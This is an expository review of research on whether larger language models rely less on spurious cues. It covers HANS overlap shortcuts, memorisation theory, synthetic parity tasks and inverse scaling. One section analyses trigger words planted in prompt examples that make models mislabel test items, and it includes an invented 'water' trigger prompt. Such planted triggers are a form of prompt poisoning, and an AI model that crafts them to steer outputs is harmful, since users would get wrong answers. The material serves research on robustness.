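Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, attribute the improvement from more passes over the same data to a small number of training examples. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This is more than McCoy and colleagues found, but less than 0.2% of the training set. When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the highest overlap, accuracy on HANS fell sharply, and after enough removals most pre-trained models did no better than models without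 pre-training. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the other models as the high-overlap, non-entailed pairs became scarcer.

Non-entailed pairs with high overlap also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on these pairs kept rising until about the tenth epoch, while its accuracy on held-out MultiNLI pairs levelled off around the fifth. A developer who stops training when the benchmark score stops improving will therefore stop before the model has learned the counterexamples as well as it could.

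The distribution of the 727 pairs also matches what models learn. About 85% of them fit the lexical-overlap shortcut but neither of the narrower ones, and BERT-base did best on that part of HANS, scoring 75.8%, compared with 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. This may help explain a disagreement about how much size matters. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on all of HANS rose from 62.5% for BERT-base to 71.4% for BERT-large, and from 74.1% to 77.1% for RoBERTa. Bandel and colleagues call such gains marginal and the gains in their own tests substantial, but they tested only the part of HANS for which MultiNLI has the most counterexamples.

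For the same reason, Tu and colleagues could improve small models by adding data from related tasks. Training BERT-base on several NLI and paraphrase datasets at once raised its HANS accuracy to 68.2%. RoBERTa-base, which already learned well from the counterexamples in MultiNLI, did not improve on HANS. On PAWS, both models improved by nine or ten points, but almost all of BERT-base's gain disappeared when the researchers removed the counterexamples from the Quora data, because the extra tasks had worked by helping the model learn from those counterexamples.

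### Other attempts to get past the shortcut

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, tried several ways to improve models' accuracy on HANS. Accuracy was near chance when they encoded the premise and hypothesis separately, which kept the model from matching their words directly, and when they subtracted the output of a simple word-based model from BERT's. Adapters, small trainable layers inserted into an otherwise frozen model, did better but never matched ordinary fine-tuning of the same model.

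Selecting the training data produced good results on both MultiNLI and HANS in only one case, when the researchers trained RoBERTa-large on about a quarter of the data, chosen to favour hard examples. The model lost its HANS gain when they added a further 13%. They found no such selection for BERT-base.

Increasing model size was the most promising change, though it didn't help at every scale. With up to four epochs of training, the four BERT models with 4 to 42 million parameters all scored between 50% and 52.3% on HANS. BERT-base scored 69% and BERT-large 77.8%. Parameter count alone doesn't explain the higher scores, because two ALBERT models with only 11 and 17 million parameters scored 69.2% and 70.5%. ALBERT reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it performs far more computation than its parameter count suggests.

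Bhargava and colleagues also found signs that models still use the overlap shortcut after partly overcoming it. They inserted random characters into words of training pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence. BERT-base's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailed pairs and fell by 29 on contradictions, even though the edit reduced the visible overlap and so should have made a model that relied on overlap predict entailment less often. They suggest one possible explanation, that the inserted characters hid the subtler evidence for non-entailment and the model fell back on the remaining overlap. If so, garbling a text could increase a model's reliance on a cue.

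All these comparisons depend a good deal on chance. In Bhargava's tests, switching to a different training program raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy from 54% to 69%, a larger change than the difference between BERT-base and BERT-large under the second program. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that fine-tuning the same BERT model repeatedly gave accuracies from 5% to 55% on non-entailed overlap items. A size comparison based on one run per model would be very weak evidence, so the medians of six runs in Bandel's study are valuable, though six runs is still a small sample.

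### What pre-training contributes

If a few hundred counterexamples are enough for a large model, it may have learned something before fine-tuning that helps it use them. Bandel and colleagues looked for this by testing models that had not been fine-tuned. They ranked 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles by the probability three GPT-2 models assigned them, then compared the perplexity of BERT and RoBERTa models on the top and bottom fifths. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the words better. BERT-large's perplexity was 4% lower than BERT-base's on the probable sentences and 15% lower on the improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% and 33%.

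They take this as evidence that larger models are better at rare material from the start, and speculate that this helps with rare counterexamples later. The evidence is suggestive at best. Perplexity can't go below 1, and the base models were already at about 2.5 on the probable sentences, so they had little room to improve. On a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to the loss that models minimise in training, the differences point the same way but are much less striking, at roughly 4% against 7% for BERT and 10% against 15% for RoBERTa. Also, an improbable sentence isn't necessarily a counterexample to a shortcut.

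Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, offers a theory of how pre-training could protect a model against cue words. BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting hidden words from their context. Let *X*₁ be the presence or absence of a spurious word, *X*₂ the rest of the text and *Y* the label. Chiang assumes that a text can be split in this way, that *X*₁ predicts *Y* well but not perfectly, and that *X*₂ determines *Y* completely. Without pre-training, a network tends to rely on *X*₁ because a single word is easier to learn from than a whole context. This tendency is known as simplicity bias.

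A pre-trained model has another simple feature available, Π = P(*X*₁ | *X*₂), the probability of the word given its context. Chiang's argument that Π is the better feature runs as follows:

1. If Π is perfectly accurate, it captures everything that the context reveals about the word. Given Π, *X*₁ and *X*₂ carry no further information about each other.
2. Since *X*₂ determines *Y*, the word can't carry any further information about the label either.
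3. Π is therefore at least as informative about the label as the word is, or in symbols, *I*(Π; *Y*) ≥ *I*(*X*₁; *Y*), where *I* is the mutual information between two variables.

In an invented example, a director's name appears in 80% of favourable reviews and 20% of unfavourable ones, with equal numbers of each, and has no other connection to the text. Relying on the name gives the right verdict 80% of the time. A perfect predictor that reads the rest of the review gives the name a probability of 0.8 if the review is favourable and 0.2 if it is unfavourable. This probability separates the two groups without error, using only the context. Chiang also proves that a simple linear classifier can learn from this probability (Π) at least as fast as from the word itself (*X*₁), so simplicity bias no longer has to favour the word.

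Real models don't predict perfectly, and fine-tuning normally uses the whole text with the cue word visible, not Π. Chiang concedes the second point and tests whether pre-training still helps, using hate-speech data in which every hateful training example mentions a minority group. Without pre-training, a model wrongly flagged 46.3% of the harmless test posts that contained words for these groups. With pre-training that never hid these words, the rate was 32.5%. It fell to 25.7% when Chiang exempted the same number of random words from hiding instead. Learning to predict the cue words therefore made a difference, as the theory implies.

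The theory doesn't include model size. One could extend it by assuming that larger models predict hidden words better and so get closer to a perfect Π, but neither Chiang nor Bandel and colleagues test this. The theory also fits HANS poorly, because overlap is a relation between two sentences, not a word that pre-training can hide.

### Does the result carry over?

HANS consists of short, artificial sentences and covers one family of cues, so the advantage of larger models might be specific to it. Tu and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are more than twice as long on average. After ordinary training on the Quora data, RoBERTa-large did no better on PAWS than RoBERTa-base (39.5% against 42.6%, with wide variation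 between runs). But ELECTRA-large beat ELECTRA-base by 18 points on the misleading reading questions, which people wrote about real passages. Artificial sentences alone therefore can't explain the effect of size, but the effect does depend on how hard it is to learn the alternative to the shortcut.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) later extended the comparison to much larger models in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They fine-tuned seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pre-trained on the same text. After fine-tuning on 16 examples from RTE, a small NLI dataset, models up to 2.7 billion parameters were at most 3 points more accurate than the smallest on the overlap part of HANS. The 13-billion model was 14 points more accurate than the smallest, and the 30-billion model was 9 points more accurate. Prompting the same models without fine-tuning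 generally gave no better results. With more training examples, the smallest models improved on ordinary items but not on HANS, while the larger ones improved on both. Paraphrase detection again showed no clear trend, but most of the models hadn't learned that task from 16 examples.

Word overlap still affects the internal representations of newer models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to measure similarity of meaning. A sentence's representation was often closer to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning than to that of its own paraphrase. The similarity models almost never made this mistake when the sentences differed in a name, but they struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed. The study doesn't compare model sizes. It also measures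 only distances between representations, so it shows that the cue is available to the models but doesn't measure how much their answers depend on it.

The evidence that larger models rely less on spurious cues is much weaker for single-word cues. Bandel and colleagues limit their conclusion to word overlap, and Chiang tested cue words on only one size of model. Results for other kinds of cue are mixed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) reports accuracies for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after training on instruction data with spurious features at rates of 10% or 90%. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the 70-billion model was the most accurate at both rates (42.4% and 38.2%). However, its accuracy also fell the most from the lower rate to the higher, by 4.2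 points compared with 1.6 for the 3-billion model. With two other training methods, the 3-billion model was the most accurate at the 90% rate.

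## Why extra capacity can help or hurt when counterexamples are rare

Larger fine-tuned models did better on word overlap, apparently because they learned more from a few hundred counterexamples in MultiNLI. But a model with enough parameters can also memorise the counterexamples one by one and follow the cue everywhere else. It makes no mistakes in training but still gets new counterexamples wrong.

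### Large models that memorise the exceptions

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in image classifiers. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The label is the type of bird and the cue is the background, because 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority groups, and the two mismatched combinations are the minority groups. In the other dataset, CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the label is hair colour, the cue is gender, and blond men are the rarest group.

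The main measure is worst-group error, the error rate in whichever group the model handles worst. A model that follows the cue can have a low average error and a very high worst-group error.

Sagawa and colleagues divided each training example's loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) by its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups counted equally. They then enlarged the models by widening a neural network for CelebA and adding features to a simpler classifier for Waterbirds. As the models grew well past the size at which they fitted every training example, average test error fell, but error on the worst-performing group rose. Smaller models gave the best results for the minority groups.

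None of these models was a pre-trained language model. The result also depends on the reweighting. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size, so extra capacity could do little further harm. Pham, Chan and colleagues, in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*, point out that the belief that size hurts minority groups comes from work with labelled groups. Developers who fine-tune a model on MultiNLI usually have no group labels. Ordinary training also does little to discourage reliance on a spurious cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression model that relying on such a cue can improve performance on data like the training data.

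### What memorising costs

Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect by counting the examples a model would have to memorise. They generated 3,000 data points, 2,700 in the majority groups and 300 in the minority groups. Each point had a clean cue and a noisy core feature, the one that really determines the label. A model that follows the cue misclassifies the 300 minority points, while one that follows the core feature misclassifies roughly 476, about 16% of all points, because of the noise. A model large enough to fit every point must memorise those its rule gets wrong, so it has fewer points to memorise if it follows the cue.

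A small model can't memorise the training examples, so it learns whichever rule has the lower training error. With ordinary training that is the cue, which has an error of 10% against the core feature's 16%. With reweighting, the minority groups make up half of the total weight, so the cue's error rises to 50% while the core feature's stays at 16%, and the small model learns the core feature instead.

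To turn this into a proof, Sagawa and colleagues studied a linear classifier whose input has three parts:

- **A core feature:** the label *y* (+1 or −1) plus random noise.
- **A spurious feature:** the cue *a* (+1 or −1) plus much less noise. It matches the label in the majority groups and contradicts it in the minority groups.
- **Noise features:** a long list of random numbers unrelated to either.

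The noise features make memorisation possible. When they far outnumber the training examples, each example has its own random pattern, and the classifier can correct its score on that example by giving weight to the pattern. In text, any detail that identifies a single training example, such as a rare surname, would work the same way.

Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. Training tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Correcting an example's score by δ through its own noise pattern adds about δ² to that sum, if the pattern has length 1.

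In an invented case, 300 of 3,000 examples are exceptions. The cue has no noise, the core feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the chosen feature gets a weight of 1.

| | Following the cue | Following the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that need a correction | 300 | about 1,500 |
| Average squared correction | 4 | 1 |
| Total cost | 1,200 | about 1,500 |

The cue gives each exception a score of −1, which needs a correction of 2. The core feature gives half of all examples a score below 1, but most of those need only a small correction. Following the cue gives a smaller sum of squared corrections here. With 375 exceptions the two sums would be equal, and with 600 the cue's sum would be 2,400. The classifier with the smallest sum would mix the two features, but it would lean further towards the cue as exceptions became rarer.

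Sagawa and colleagues prove the general version. A classifier that follows the cue has to memorise more examples as the minority grows, while one that follows the core feature has to memorise more as the whole training set grows. When the minority is small enough and there are enough noise features, worst-group error is at least two thirds. Without noise features, the reweighted classifier can keep it below one quarter. Memorising the minority examples in training doesn't help with new ones, because their noise patterns are different, so the classifier follows the cue.

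The argument also explains why reweighting stops working in large models. Once a model fits every example, its losses are all close to zero, so multiplying them by a larger weight changes almost nothing. Sagawa and colleagues had more success with subsampling, which discards majority examples until the groups are the same size. Subsampling the generated data would leave 600 points. The cue would be wrong on 300 of them and the core feature on only about 95, so even a large model would have less to memorise if it used the core feature.

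### Small models that rely on the cue

Under ordinary training, limited capacity may also lead a language model to rely on cues. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned TinyBERT, a version of BERT with 4 million parameters, on MultiNLI. They expected a model this small to learn mainly the cues, and they used its errors to find them.

Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of these, it had answered "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had answered "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words. Negation and word overlap are the two best-known cues in the dataset, and they turned up in the small model's errors without anyone specifying them in advance. Sanh and colleagues did not sort BERT-base's errors in the same way, but they compared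 the two models' accuracy. The "hard" items below are those that a hypothesis-only model can't label correctly.

| Accuracy (%) | MultiNLI | MultiNLI, hard items | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9 | 46.7 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 77.0 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| BERT-base, trained against TinyBERT | 81.4 | 76.5 | 81.1 | 56.4 |

The hard items matter because they cover cues inside the hypothesis, including single words such as "never", as well as word overlap. TinyBERT's accuracy drops by 20 points on them, and BERT-base's by under 8. BERT-base keeps about 85% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with about 40% for TinyBERT. The smaller model is more exposed on every measure, although with 4 million parameters it is an extreme case.

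This is consistent with the results on Waterbirds. Sagawa's small models stopped relying on the cue because reweighting made the exceptions count as much as everything else. TinyBERT's training didn't give exceptions that extra weight, so a cue that is usually right was the best rule available to a model that couldn't learn much of the real task.

In the last row of the table, Sanh and colleagues used the mistakes of the small model, TinyBERT, to train BERT-base. They froze TinyBERT after its training and, while training BERT-base, added the two models' scores for each label before calculating the loss, a method called a product of experts. When TinyBERT is confidently right about an example, the combined answer is already right, so BERT-base learns little from it. BERT-base learns most from the exceptions, where it has to outweigh TinyBERT's confident wrong answer. After training, BERT-base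 works alone. Its accuracy more than doubled on the misleading HANS items, but fell by 3 points on MultiNLI and 17 on the HANS items where overlap helps.

The method works only if the helper model is weak enough. When a 41-million-parameter BERT replaced TinyBERT as the helper, BERT-base scored 97% on the non-entailed HANS items but only 3% on the entailed ones and 28% on MultiNLI. It had switched from almost always answering "entailed" for overlapping sentences to almost always answering "non-entailed". The larger helper had probably already learned much of the real task, so training BERT-base only on the helper's errors kept it from learning both the cues and the task.

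### When exceptions teach the rule

In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026), a larger model doesn't end up relying on the cue, even though the cue is right 90% of the time. Chou and Hoang trained very small transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT, from scratch to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 is odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number is odd or even. For 3, 8, 14, 6 and 2, the sum is 33, which is odd, but the largest number is even, so the cue gives the wrong answer.

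They varied the cue ratio *r*, the share of the 16,384 training examples in which the cue gives the right answer. They trained each model 30 times from different starting points and counted a run as successful if the model ever got all 2,048 anti-shortcut test items right. The models differed in both their number of layers and their number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which inputs to combine.

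| Successful runs | *r* = 0.50 | *r* = 0.70 | *r* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

As the cue became more reliable, the one-layer models got stuck relying on it, while the two-layer models became more likely to learn the true rule. In the successful two-layer runs at *r* = 0.90, accuracy on the anti-shortcut items first fell towards zero and then rose to 100%, sometimes only after thousands of passes through the data.

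Chou and Hoang explain this with vanishing gradients. A gradient is the direction and size of the change that an example produces in the model's weights, and its size depends on how wrong the model is. Suppose a model has learned to rely on the cue and gives the answer it suggests a probability of *r* = 0.9. When the cue is right, the error is 0.1, so the example has little further effect. When the cue is wrong, the error is 0.9, so the exception has nine times the effect of an ordinary example, or *r*/(1 − *r*) times in general. At *r* = 0.50, the two kinds of example have equal effect. Chou and Hoang call the state in which the ordinary examples have almost stopped contributing shortcut saturation, and they propose that it lets the exceptions reshape a model that has the capacity to learn another rule.

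But the ratio of nine can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary examples are also nine times as common, which makes the total pulls equal. The one-layer models seem to have stopped at this balance. With one head and *r* = 0.90, the measured ratio was 8.8 and the two gradients pointed in almost opposite directions. To get past this point, a model needs a change that helps with the exceptions without hurting performance on the ordinary examples. Chou and Hoang suggest that the second layer makes this possible, because it can compute the true rule while the first still holds the cue. In the two-layer, two-head models, the ratio averaged 16.8 by the end of training. They acknowledge that their measurements are correlations and that they didn't test the account by intervening on the gradients.

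At *r* = 0.50 the cue carries no information, so a model that fails there has failed to learn the task at all, rather than relied on the cue. A reliable cue may help partly because learning it first teaches the model something it needs for the task. To use the largest number, a model must learn which numbers are odd, and it needs this for the sum too. Chou and Hoang's measure of how well a model's heads encode odd and even supports this reading. For the two-layer, two-head models, it was 0.80 at *r* = 0.90, when the cue was at its strongest inside the network, and 0.29 at *r* = 0.50. Learning that "never" goes with contradiction would teach a language model much less about entailment.

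A second layer does not help on every task. When the label was the remainder of the sum after division by 3 and the cue was the remainder of the largest number, a one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs at its best ratio, while no two-layer model exceeded 27%. With numbers only up to 10, the odd-or-even task was easy enough that the two-layer, two-head model succeeded in all ten runs at every ratio. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached 100% at *r* = 0.90, but 15 of those later went back to using the cue.

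### When the cue blocks the rule

Vanishing gradients can also hinder learning of the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network on a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ (exclusive or, or XOR), and neither input alone predicts the label. A third input, the cue, agrees with the label except in a share λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are noise. The network gets fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise any.

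Early in training, the weight on the cue grows exponentially, while the weights that would detect XOR start far behind. The network soon classifies the ordinary examples with confidence, so their gradients shrink. Because those examples also contain information about XOR, learning of XOR nearly stops. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the number of inputs *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even after enough training to learn XOR without the cue. The proof covers a wide range of network widths, so adding neurons within that range doesn't prevent this failure.

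The outcome seems to change when exceptions keep a fixed share of the data. In simulations with a large enough λ, the exceptions eventually pushed back against the cue, and some neurons learned XOR while others kept the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar don't have a full proof for this case, but in a simplified model of one neuron the true rule grows at the rate

*R* = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This gives about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. Learning the rule would therefore take about 29 times as long with 0.1% exceptions as with 10%. That fits the finding that BERT and RoBERTa kept improving on HANS long after their ordinary accuracy had levelled off.

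### Which prediction applies

Extra capacity should make a model rely more on a spurious cue when three conditions hold: the model can fit every training example, memorising the exceptions is easier than learning the true rule, and a smaller model would have avoided the cue. Sagawa's experiments met the last condition by reweighting the groups. Ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't meet it. TinyBERT, for example, is small but still scores near zero on the HANS items where the cue points to the wrong answer.

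Extra capacity should reduce reliance on spurious cues when only the larger model can learn the true rule and it has enough exceptions and training to do so. Pre-training probably helps meet these conditions. Sagawa's linear classifier had to work with the features it was given, and Chou and Hoang's transformers had to learn what an odd number is, whereas RoBERTa-large starts fine-tuning with a good deal of knowledge about grammar. This makes the true rule easier to learn without making the exceptions any easier to memorise.

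Accuracy on *new* exceptions can show whether a larger model has learned the true rule or memorised the exceptions. The HANS sentences were not in MultiNLI, so RoBERTa-large's high accuracy on the misleading overlap items can't come from memorising individual pairs. On PAWS, RoBERTa-large did no better than RoBERTa-base on new exceptions, so its extra capacity had not helped it learn the true rule. Neither result settles what happens with a cue such as "not", where a larger model might learn the rule in one dataset and memorise the exceptions in another.

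## Trigger words planted in prompts: larger models follow them more

Fine-tuned models can learn to resist a shortcut if their training data contains enough counterexamples, such as the few hundred exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut in MultiNLI. A prompt holds only a handful of examples and may contain no exceptions. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested models on such prompts in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They planted a meaningless word in the examples of one label, then put the same word into test texts with the other label. The models often predicted the label that the word had appeared with in the prompt, and Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models do so more.

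### A prompt with a planted trigger

In this invented prompt of the same kind, the trigger is the word "water" at the end of every favourable review:

| Text | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A warm and very funny film water | positive |
| The plot makes no sense | negative |
| Superb acting from the whole cast water | positive |
| Two hours of boredom | negative |
| **Test item:** A tired, predictable sequel water | ? |

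The last review is negative, but a model that relies on the trigger will label it "positive". Tang and colleagues built an anti-shortcut test set by adding the trigger to every test text whose correct label differed from the label paired with the trigger in the prompt.

The main tests used prompts with four examples and two triggers, a common word and the sentence "This is a shortcut." (The paper gives the word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another.) Other tests used strings of letters such as "cf", symbols, rare words such as "solipsism", and a writing style, with the texts of one label rewritten in Shakespearean or biblical English. All of these lowered accuracy. Of the four classification datasets, SST-2, MR and CR contain film or product reviews, and OLID contains social media posts labelled as offensive or not.

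Two controls tested whether the triggers simply made the texts harder to understand. Triggers in the prompt alone changed accuracy on ordinary test texts by less than 5 points in nearly every case, and triggers in the test texts alone changed it by less than 4. The large drops appeared only when the trigger was in both the prompt and the test text.

### Drops by model size

The table gives the drops in percentage points. The averages cover all four datasets for the OPT models but exclude OLID for the GPT2 models, because they labelled every OLID post as offensive.

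| Model | SST-2 accuracy, no trigger (%) | SST-2 drop, word | SST-2 drop, sentence | Average drop, word | Average drop, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 50.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT2-large | 63.3 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

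On SST-2, the word trigger lowered OPT-2.7B's score by 0.8 points, OPT-6.7B's by 8.5 and OPT-13B's by 20.6. The chart on the paper's first page compares these three models, but the trend looks steadier there than it is because the chart leaves out OPT-1.3B, which lost more than OPT-2.7B. On average, the word affected OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B about equally and OPT-13B twice as much, so the trend depends heavily on OPT-13B. There is hardly any trend with the sentence trigger.

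Accuracy on the anti-shortcut items is similarly mixed across model sizes. With the word trigger, OPT-13B averages 71.1%, the lowest of the four OPT models, while the others average between 75.3% and 77.4%. With the sentence trigger, OPT-13B and OPT-6.7B both score about 57%, a little above the two smaller models.

The GPT2 comparison is even weaker evidence. GPT2-base scored near chance even without the triggers, so its small drops are hard to interpret. GPT2-large lost far more accuracy than any of the OPT models, falling to 12.2% on SST-2 with the word trigger. It has fewer parameters than any of them, so size doesn't explain why the GPT2 models were more susceptible than the OPT models.

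Tang and colleagues also claim that larger models rely more on triggers when they extract information from a text. In one test, the prompt marked the name of a film's director with symbols such as "##", and the test item put the same marks around an actor's name. Their figures for OPT contradict the claim. With word triggers, the drop on this task shrank as the models grew, from 15.6 points for OPT-1.3B to 13.9 for OPT-2.7B, 6.8 for OPT-6.7B and 6.6 for OPT-13B. On a second extraction task, finding departure dates in flight enquiries, the drop did not increase with size among the OPT models either.

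The first control measures performance when the trigger stays in the prompt but is absent from the test text, so it also gives a rough estimate of what input editing could gain. On SST-2, deleting the trigger word would gain OPT-13B about 19 points and OPT-2.7B about 2, while deleting the trigger sentence would gain each about 30. The estimate is rough because the ordinary test set contains both labels and the anti-shortcut set contains only one. Still, it suggests that the larger model can gain much more than the smaller one from deleting one trigger, but no more from deleting another.

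### Position, repetition and the quality of the prompt

A trigger reduced performance most at the end of the text and least when its position varied at random. Repeating the trigger up to eight times increased the drop, while adding more examples to the prompt reduced it. The drop was largest with two examples for the three smaller OPT models and with four for OPT-13B.

Choosing better examples didn't help. Tang and colleagues sorted prompts into good, medium and bad by their accuracy on ordinary validation texts, and models were just as susceptible to the trigger with the good ones. This is unsurprising because those texts don't contain the trigger, so accuracy on them doesn't show which prompts protect against it.

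The oddest result is that, in prompts with eight examples, planting the trigger in just one caused a larger drop than planting it in all four examples of the target label. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are remarkably good at spotting shortcuts. But if the models were inferring a rule from the examples, four triggers should have had a larger effect than one.

Copying would explain the trigger effect better. A model could find where the last words of the test text appeared earlier and repeat the label that followed. One occurrence is enough, and copying works best when the trigger sits right before the label, which is where Tang and colleagues found the largest drops. Researchers have found circuits in language models, called induction heads, that continue repeated patterns in much this way, but nobody has shown that they cause the trigger effect.

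### Bias or successful learning?

Two rules fit every example in the "water" prompt: favourable reviews are positive, and reviews that end in "water" are positive. Nothing in the prompt marks the second rule as unintended. A person would ignore it because of what they know about reviews and the word "positive". But a model that learns better from examples should pick up both rules better, so a larger drop might just result from better in-context learning.

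Larger models seem to learn more from the labels in a prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the examples, marking favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the prompt scores below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Larger models also did better than small ones when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", which a model can interpret only from the examples. The comparison includes three PaLM models from Google that differ only in size, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

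This supports the explanation in principle, but it fits the trigger results poorly. In Jerry Wei and colleagues' tests, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing when all the labels were swapped. GPT2-large, with under a billion parameters, fell far below that level when it followed Tang's triggers. Following a trigger must therefore be much easier than learning a rule that contradicts the meaning of the labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that even large models usually learned swapped labels significantly less well than normal ones.

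Adding one exception to the prompt, an unfavourable review that ends in "water" but is labelled "negative", would help settle the question. Only the sentiment rule would then fit all the examples. A model that learns well from examples should largely ignore the trigger in this case, so if larger models are better learners, their drops should shrink the most. If their drops stayed large, they would be relying on the word despite the counterexample.

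A second control would measure how well each model learns the trigger when nothing else in the text predicts the label. The labels could be "foo" and "bar", assigned only by whether the text ends in "water", with favourable and unfavourable reviews equally common under both. If OPT-13B learned this rule much better than OPT-2.7B, its larger drop on SST-2 would look like a by-product of its better learning ability. Tang's controls can't rule this out, because they test only whether the trigger damages the texts.

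The drop is a risk for someone using the model under either explanation. A person who writes four examples can easily create a pattern by accident, and a model that follows it will give wrong answers however well it has learned.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

OPT-13B's lower accuracy on word-trigger items is a case of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models get larger. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected other cases. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 submissions. The organisers checked each winner on models that the contestants couldn't access, and people agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. The organisers awarded only third prizes, partly because many tasks didn't convincingly show that the failures would matter in the real world.

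McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- **A strong prior.** The model repeats something it memorised in training instead of following the prompt. Asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", it writes "fonder".
- **Unwanted imitation.** The model reproduces mistakes that are common in human writing, such as errors of logic.
- **A distractor task.** The model does an easier task that resembles the real one.
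- **Misleading examples.** The examples in the prompt have correct labels but share a pattern that doesn't hold for the test item.

Tang's triggers belong with the misleading examples. The closest prize task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In all ten examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. In the test item, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet costs him $46.70 on average, so taking it was a bad decision, but a model that has learned to classify bets by their outcome will answer that it was a good one. The pattern depends on what the examples mean, so deleting a word wouldn't remove it.

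NeQA is a distractor task. The contestants inserted "not" into multiple-choice questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. According to McKenzie and colleagues, small models can't handle the format and answer at random. Larger ones identify a beagle as a dog but miss the "not", so they confidently choose the wrong answer. A still larger model might also handle the negation, and accuracy would then recover.

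The first cause is in some tension with the idea that larger models learn more from prompts. One task's prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, and larger models are more likely to answer 3, so they follow the prompt less. One difference is that this prompt gives a single instruction, whereas Jerry Wei and colleagues gave 16 examples of each label. The effect of size may therefore depend on how the prompt presents the new information.

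### Trends that later reversed

Jason Wei, Najoung Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the prize tasks on PaLM, whose largest version took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. These are its accuracies on six of the tasks, where guessing would score 50%:

| Accuracy (%) | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA (distractor) | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
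| Significant figures (distractor) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Hindsight Neglect (misleading examples) | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Modus Tollens (imitation) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Altered quotes (strong prior) | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefined symbols (strong prior) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

As models grew, accuracy on six of the 11 tasks fell and then recovered (a U-shape). It kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one. Jason Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one.

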